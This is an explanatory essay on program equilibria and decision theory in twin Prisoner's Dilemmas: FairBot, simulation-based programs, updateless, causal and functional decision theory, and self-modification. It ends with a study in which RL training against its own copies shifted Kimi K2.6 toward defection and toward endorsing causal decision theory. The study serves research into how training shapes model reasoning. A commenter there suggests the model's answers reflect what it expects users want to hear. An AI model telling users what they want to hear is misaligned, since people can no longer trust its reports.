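Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, used Lean 4, software that checks every step of a proof, to prove results about length-limited programs. They confirmed that the limited FairBot cooperates with its copy when k is large, and settled an open question about how it plays against a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent defects. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns either program into the other, and turns any proof into an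 equally long proof of the swapped statement. The two programs must therefore make opposite moves. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and gets 3, while the other program cooperates and gets 0.

Duclaux and colleagues also considered programs that know only part of each other's code. Suppose each player could switch to a program that makes any move they like and looks the same to the opponent. Then, if neither player randomises, program equilibria have exactly the same outcomes as the game's ordinary equilibria, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma the only such outcome is mutual defection. Partial knowledge helps the programs cooperate only if it reveals something about how the other program will act.

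Other programs avoid long proofs by simulating the opponent. Two programs that only simulate each other never finish, but they do finish if each cooperates outright with a probability of 1% and otherwise simulates the other and copies its move. The chain of simulations then ends after about 100 levels on average, and every program in it cooperates. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) reports that pairs of such programs are in equilibrium and cooperate. Against an opponent that always defects, such a program cooperates only 1% of the time, so its average payoff is 0.99 instead of 1. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer showed that without a shared source of randomness, simulation cannot achieve everything that program equilibria can achieve in general.

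The 2022 note also describes a program that cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". The naive program in Part I went wrong because it could prove statements of this form about moves it did not make. They are harmless here because the program cooperates whenever it finds the proof, which makes the "if" clause true. Two copies can prove the statement immediately, since their outputs must match.

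### Updateless decision theory and sacrifice

Cooperating with a copy in the Prisoner's Dilemma benefits both players. A reader of Part II asked what two identical agents would do in a game where only one of them benefits:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |
| **Row 2** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The row player will choose row 1, which can only help. The column player must then decide whether to lose 1 so that its copy can gain 2. orthonormal answered that causal and timeless decision theory would both choose column 2. The column player's payoff is never above 0, so no deal can make the sacrifice worthwhile. A clique program could choose either column, depending on which exception its programmer wrote.

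orthonormal added that updateless decision theory would choose column 1 against itself in some circumstances. This theory grew out of Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which asks how a decision algorithm should choose its output, given its own source code and a string containing all its memories and sensory data. An updateless agent picks the policy that looks best before it learns which situation it is in, and then follows that policy even if its situation turns out to be a bad one.

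orthonormal did not spell out the circumstances, but a fair coin that assigns the roles provides a simple case. If both copies follow the policy "choose row 1 as the row player and column 1 as the column player", each has an even chance of getting 2 or −1. The policy is worth (2 − 1)/2, or 0.5, on average, while refusing to sacrifice is worth 0. An updateless agent therefore accepts the loss when the coin makes it the column player. A timeless agent that already knows its role refuses.

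The policy can be worthwhile even if the coin is biased. If an agent has probability p of being the row player, the policy's expected value is 2p − (1 − p), or 3p − 1, which is positive whenever p is above one third. The reader had also asked whether an agent would keep sacrificing if some outside force always gave it the losing role. On this calculation, an updateless agent that expected this from the start would refuse, because p would be 0 and the policy would be worth −1.

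## Whether defecting against a copy is a mistake, and what trained models do

All of these repairs assume that a program ought to cooperate with its copy. A causal decision theorist can reject that assumption and argue that X plays correctly in a bad situation.

### The case for defecting

The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper in 1978, and David Lewis in 1979, observed that a Prisoner's Dilemma between psychological twins is a Newcomb problem for each player, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causal decision theory. The payoffs have the same structure. X gets 2 if the copy cooperates, which corresponds to the money in the opaque box, plus 1 if X defects, which corresponds to the money in the clear box. X's move can't change what the copy does, so X should take the extra 1. A friend who could see the copy's move, and who cared only about X's payoff,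 would advise X to defect whatever that move was.

Programs that cooperate with their copies still get 2, while X gets 1. The causal theorist replies that the cooperators had better options. A cooperator whose copy cooperates could have got 3 by defecting, while X, whose copy defects, would have got 0 by cooperating. On this view X chose the better of its two options and the cooperators didn't, so X's lower payoff doesn't show that defecting was irrational.

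Making the copy perfect does not weaken this defence. The encyclopedia cites Howard Sobel's argument that a perfectly accurate predictor doesn't change Newcomb's problem, because someone who takes one box is certain to get the million but would still have done better by taking both. Likewise, a program that cooperates with a perfect copy is certain to get 2 but supposedly would have got 3 by defecting.

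The causal theorist can also admit that a cooperative disposition is worth having. The encyclopedia's entry separates whether to cultivate a disposition from whether the resulting act is rational. A defender of X can therefore agree with Vaniver that the programmer should have submitted a different program, and still hold that X, given its code, makes the right move.

### Which outcomes are possible

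Supporters of cooperation deny that the payoff of 3 was ever available, since a deterministic program always makes the same move as its copy. The writer Douglas Hofstadter used the word "superrationality" for the idea that identical reasoners will reach the same conclusion, so each should choose as if choosing for both. This game also has no one who sets out to reward irrationality, as one might suspect Newcomb's predictor of doing, because X meets only its own code running elsewhere.

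The causal calculation can also make X mispredict its own payoff. Suppose X starts 90% confident that the copy will cooperate. It values cooperating at 1.8 and defecting at 2.8, so it defects, but it gets only 1 because the copy defects too. If X instead treats its own inclination to defect as evidence about the copy, its confidence falls towards zero and it correctly values defecting at 1. It then values cooperating at 0, but it never learns whether that value is right because it never cooperates.

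The two sides disagree about what the copy would have done if the defector had cooperated. In *One David Lewis defects on another* (2026), transhumanist_atom_understander imagines two identical robots loyal to opposing gangs. Each would serve an extra month in prison to put the other away for a year, so neither would cooperate out of kindness. The writer would tell a robot that defected, "if you had cooperated, the other one would have cooperated too." A robot that agreed with Lewis would answer that the other robot defected and would have done so regardless.

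Ordinary English doesn't settle whether defecting against a copy is a mistake. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz considers a case of Newcomb's problem in which the opaque box is empty. The natural answer to "what would happen if you took only that box?" is that you would get an empty box. He accepts that another reading, on which the box would have been full, becomes available when the predictor is highly reliable. A perfect copy is as reliable as a predictor can be.

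The appeal to impossibility is also weaker than it seems. If X is a deterministic program that defects, it cannot cooperate, so "both cooperate" is just as impossible as "X cooperates and the copy defects". Anyone who compares X's two moves must therefore imagine something impossible and decide which facts to hold fixed. The causal theorist holds fixed the copy's actual move, while the supporter of cooperation holds fixed the fact that the two moves match.

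Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed, takes the second course. The agent works out what would follow if its decision function had a different output wherever it runs. Schwarz objects that this means supposing a mathematical falsehood, and that nobody has a good model of how to do so. In mathematics, anything follows from a false assumption, which is the same problem that naive decision theory had with spurious proofs.

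Yudkowsky and Soares described the problem as open. In *A cat-belling problem for FDT* (2026), jessicata goes further, arguing that the counterfactuals FDT needs do not exist, so the theory is ill-defined. That would count against FDT as a general method for choosing, but a program can cooperate with its copy without it. PrudentBot does so using ordinary proofs about what programs actually do.

### Whether cooperators really do better

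Schwarz finds the advice to cooperate with a twin "insane", but grants that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. He also questions the claim that agents who follow functional decision theory do better. The defector gets more if we compare agents facing the same options, with the other player's move already settled, but the cooperator can get more if we count how an agent's disposition affects the options it faces. The second comparison suits an engineer deciding what kind of agent to build, though the result still depends on the environment, since someone might punish agents for following functional decision theory.

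In his most pointed example, a man is deciding whether to have children. He knows that children would make him miserable, but he values existing, and he believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If followers of the theory didn't have children, he would probably not exist. So the theory recommends having them, and he lives a worse life than a causal decision theorist would. This choice has the same structure as the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy, with his father in place of the copy, but far fewer people would agree with the theory's recommendation here.

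Schwarz would rather get cooperation by changing what the agent wants. A causal agent that cares as much about its twin's prison sentence as about its own will stay silent. In the payoff table here, cooperating lowers X's payoff by 1 and raises the copy's by 2, so a causal X cooperates if it cares more than half as much about the copy's payoff as about its own.

This changes the game, in which X gives no weight to the copy's payoff. An X that gives weight to every opponent's payoff will cooperate with a program that always defects, and get 0. An X that gives weight only to its copies' payoffs avoids this, but its programmer has then put the clique rule into the payoffs. Schwarz concedes that purely selfish agents in a world like ours might do better over a lifetime by following functional decision theory, but he does not think this makes the theory's advice correct.

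The measure of success is less open to dispute in orthonormal's tournament, because each programmer wants a program that earns a high payoff. By that measure, X is a worse entry than PrudentBot when the tournament includes copies.

### Rewriting the program before it meets a copy

People often add that a causal agent would rewrite itself to fix the problem if it could. Suppose X can rewrite its code on Monday, and on Tuesday someone copies it and makes the two play each other. If X leaves its code alone, it gets 1. If it turns itself into a program that cooperates with its copies, the copy inherits the change and X gets 2. The rewrite causes the copy's cooperation, so causal decision theory recommends it. LessWrong writers call the result "Son-of-CDT".

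The argument does not cover a copy that someone made on Sunday. Suppose that on Monday each program can rewrite itself in isolation, and on Tuesday they play without seeing each other's new code. X's rewrite does not affect what the other program does. Becoming a cooperator would lower X's payoff by 1 whatever the other program had become, so X remains a defector, and so does its copy. Both get 1, even though they would also have made the same choice about rewriting.

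If the programs can read each other's new code before playing, X has a reason to rewrite itself even when its opponent is the Sunday copy. As in Vaniver's table, becoming a program that cooperates only with its copy never lowers X's payoff, and raises it by 1 if the other program does the same. The same distinction applies to predictors. Son-of-CDT will take one box if Omega examines it after the rewrite, but both boxes if Omega made its prediction before the rewrite, even if Omega foresaw it.

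Self-modification therefore produces cooperation only with opponents that the rewrite can affect. A causal theorist will find this division natural, but it looks arbitrary to anyone who thinks it matters only whether the moves match, because the Sunday copy may match X just as reliably as a later one.

### Copies that do not match perfectly

*Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that the case for cooperating requires the players to be alike only in how they decide such dilemmas, so a different hair colour or taste in food would make no difference. The post concludes that two rational players are copies in the relevant sense. That guarantees that they make the same move, provided that rationality settles on a single answer, but it doesn't guarantee that they cooperate. If the causal theorist is right, they both defect.

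When the match is imperfect, the unequal outcomes become possible, so the argument for cooperating needs probabilities. Evidential decision theory treats an act as evidence about everything else, including the copy's move, and recommends the act that would be the best news. Suppose the other player makes the same move as X with probability q, whichever move X makes. Cooperating is then worth 2q, and defecting is worth q + 3(1 − q), or 3 − 2q. Cooperating is better when q is above 75%.

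| Chance that the moves match | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 75% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 100% | 2 | 1 |

The threshold depends on the payoffs. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, which Heighn reproduces in *Psychological Twin Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022), each player gets $1,000,000 if the other cooperates and an extra $1,000 for defecting. Any match probability above 50.05% then favours cooperating. Causal decision theory recommends defecting in both versions, whatever the match probability.

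Under the payoff table, an evidential agent cooperates only if its own cooperation, compared with its defection, raises the probability that the other player cooperates by more than 50 percentage points. A high rate of matching moves does not guarantee this. If two unrelated players each defect 99% of the time, their moves match about 98% of the time, but one player's cooperation is no evidence about the other's. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 0.02, compared with 1.02 for defecting.

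### Training a language model against itself

Copies of a language model are often imperfect in this sense. They have the same weights, the numbers learned in training, but each usually picks its words using separate random draws. Two copies given the same prompt are therefore equally likely to cooperate, but they may make different moves. In 2026, *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* reported the results of training Moonshot AI's language model Kimi K2.6 to play against copies of itself.

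The post's standard payoffs are 1 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection, and, if only one player defects, 2 for the defector and −1 for the cooperator. Each is 1 less than the payoff used here, so comparisons between moves are unchanged. Some prompts used 10 instead of 2, in which case an evidential agent should cooperate only if the match probability exceeds about 92%.

The right move for such an agent also depends on how much it knows about itself. If Kimi knew exactly how often it cooperated, it would learn nothing more about its copy from its own move, and it should defect. If it thought every rate from 0% to 100% equally likely, cooperating would raise its estimate of the chance that the copy cooperates to two thirds, which is still too low to justify cooperating under the standard payoffs. If it knew that it either always cooperated or always defected, the moves would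 certainly match, and it should cooperate. Defecting in this experiment therefore doesn't always conflict with evidential decision theory.

The researchers wrote 32 prompts, each describing a one-shot game against another instance of the model reading the same prompt. In one, two stallholders at a fair choose whether to hold or slash their prices. In another, each copy writes a haiku, and mentioning a river counts as cooperating. The prompts avoided terms such as "prisoner", "defect" and "Newcomb", but Kimi reliably recognised the game. Kimi answered every prompt 16 times at each of the 70 training steps.

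Each answer's grade was its average payoff against the other 15 in its group. Training then made answers with above-average grades more likely and those with below-average grades less likely. Suppose 8 of the 16 cooperate, under the standard payoffs:

- A cooperator meets 7 cooperators and 8 defectors, so its grade is (7 − 8)/15, or −1/15.
- A defector meets 8 cooperators and 7 defectors, so its grade is (16 + 0)/15, or 16/15.

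Each defector's grade is 17/30 above the group's average of 1/2, and each cooperator's is 17/30 below it. Training therefore favours defection, as it does in any mixed group. If all 16 cooperate, each gets a grade of 1, but none is above average, so training doesn't reinforce their cooperation.

Like X's calculation, this grading compares one answer with another while holding the rest of the group fixed, although the resulting update changes how every future copy plays. The average score fell as training went on. In a sample answer to the stallholder game from the first step, the model reasoned that identical copies would choose alike and held its price. In a sample from step 70, it noted that the copy would reason identically, but slashed its price because that was the dominant strategy.

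A commenter on the post showed that the same thing happens in Newcomb's problem. Let p be the model's probability of taking one box, and let its reward be 10p, minus 1 if it takes one box. A model that always takes one box gets 9, and one that always takes both gets 0. But all the answers in a group come from the same model and share the same p, so those that take both boxes score 1 more than those that take one, and training drives p down.

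In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied settings where rewards depend on an agent's policy as well as its actual move. They proved that, with enough exploration, a class of learning algorithms that estimate the value of each action can settle only on policies characteristic of causal decision theory. Kimi's training used a different kind of algorithm, so the theorem does not directly cover it, but the group of 16 shows a similar pressure.

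Other training arrangements could remove that pressure. A reader of a blog by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out that if both copies used the same random draws, they would always make the same move, and training would not produce causal behaviour. Another option is to reward each copy for the pair's total payoff. Under the standard payoffs, cooperating always raises that total by 1, so training would favour it. This applies Schwarz's remedy by building concern for the other player into the reward.

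Training Kimi to defect unsurprisingly made it defect. Kimi also became 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory when the researchers asked it, in 1,000 samples, which decision theory is correct.

They also used DTBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about decision theory. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes 407 questions that test how well a model reasons about such problems and another 130 that test its attitudes. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives the example of whether a model recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

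Kimi's answers to 24 of the 130 attitude questions changed from agreeing only with evidential decision theory to agreeing only with causal decision theory, and 2 changed the other way. Only 3 of those 24 questions were about a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy. Another 7 involved a predictor and 3 were abstract, so the change went beyond the game Kimi had practised. Kimi still answered just under 90% of the reasoning questions correctly, so a general loss of ability probably doesn't explain the change.

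It is less clear that Kimi had acquired a settled view. It called cooperating in a twin Prisoner's Dilemma irrational in none of 20 answers before training and in 18 of 20 afterwards. Yet when the researchers asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same game, it said no all 20 times, both before and after training. In its reasoning, it tended to persuade itself of LessWrong's view that cooperation is rational. One commenter argued more generally that such questions reveal what a model expects its user to want to hear.

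The researchers claim only to have shown that the effect is possible, in a simplified setting designed to produce it with few resources. They think companies are very unlikely to train their released models on games that mirror the twin Prisoner's Dilemma so directly. More ordinary training with several agents might involve similar pressures on a much larger scale, but they could be weaker and less consistent, and further training might easily override them. The researchers have no good estimate of how large the effect would be in practice.
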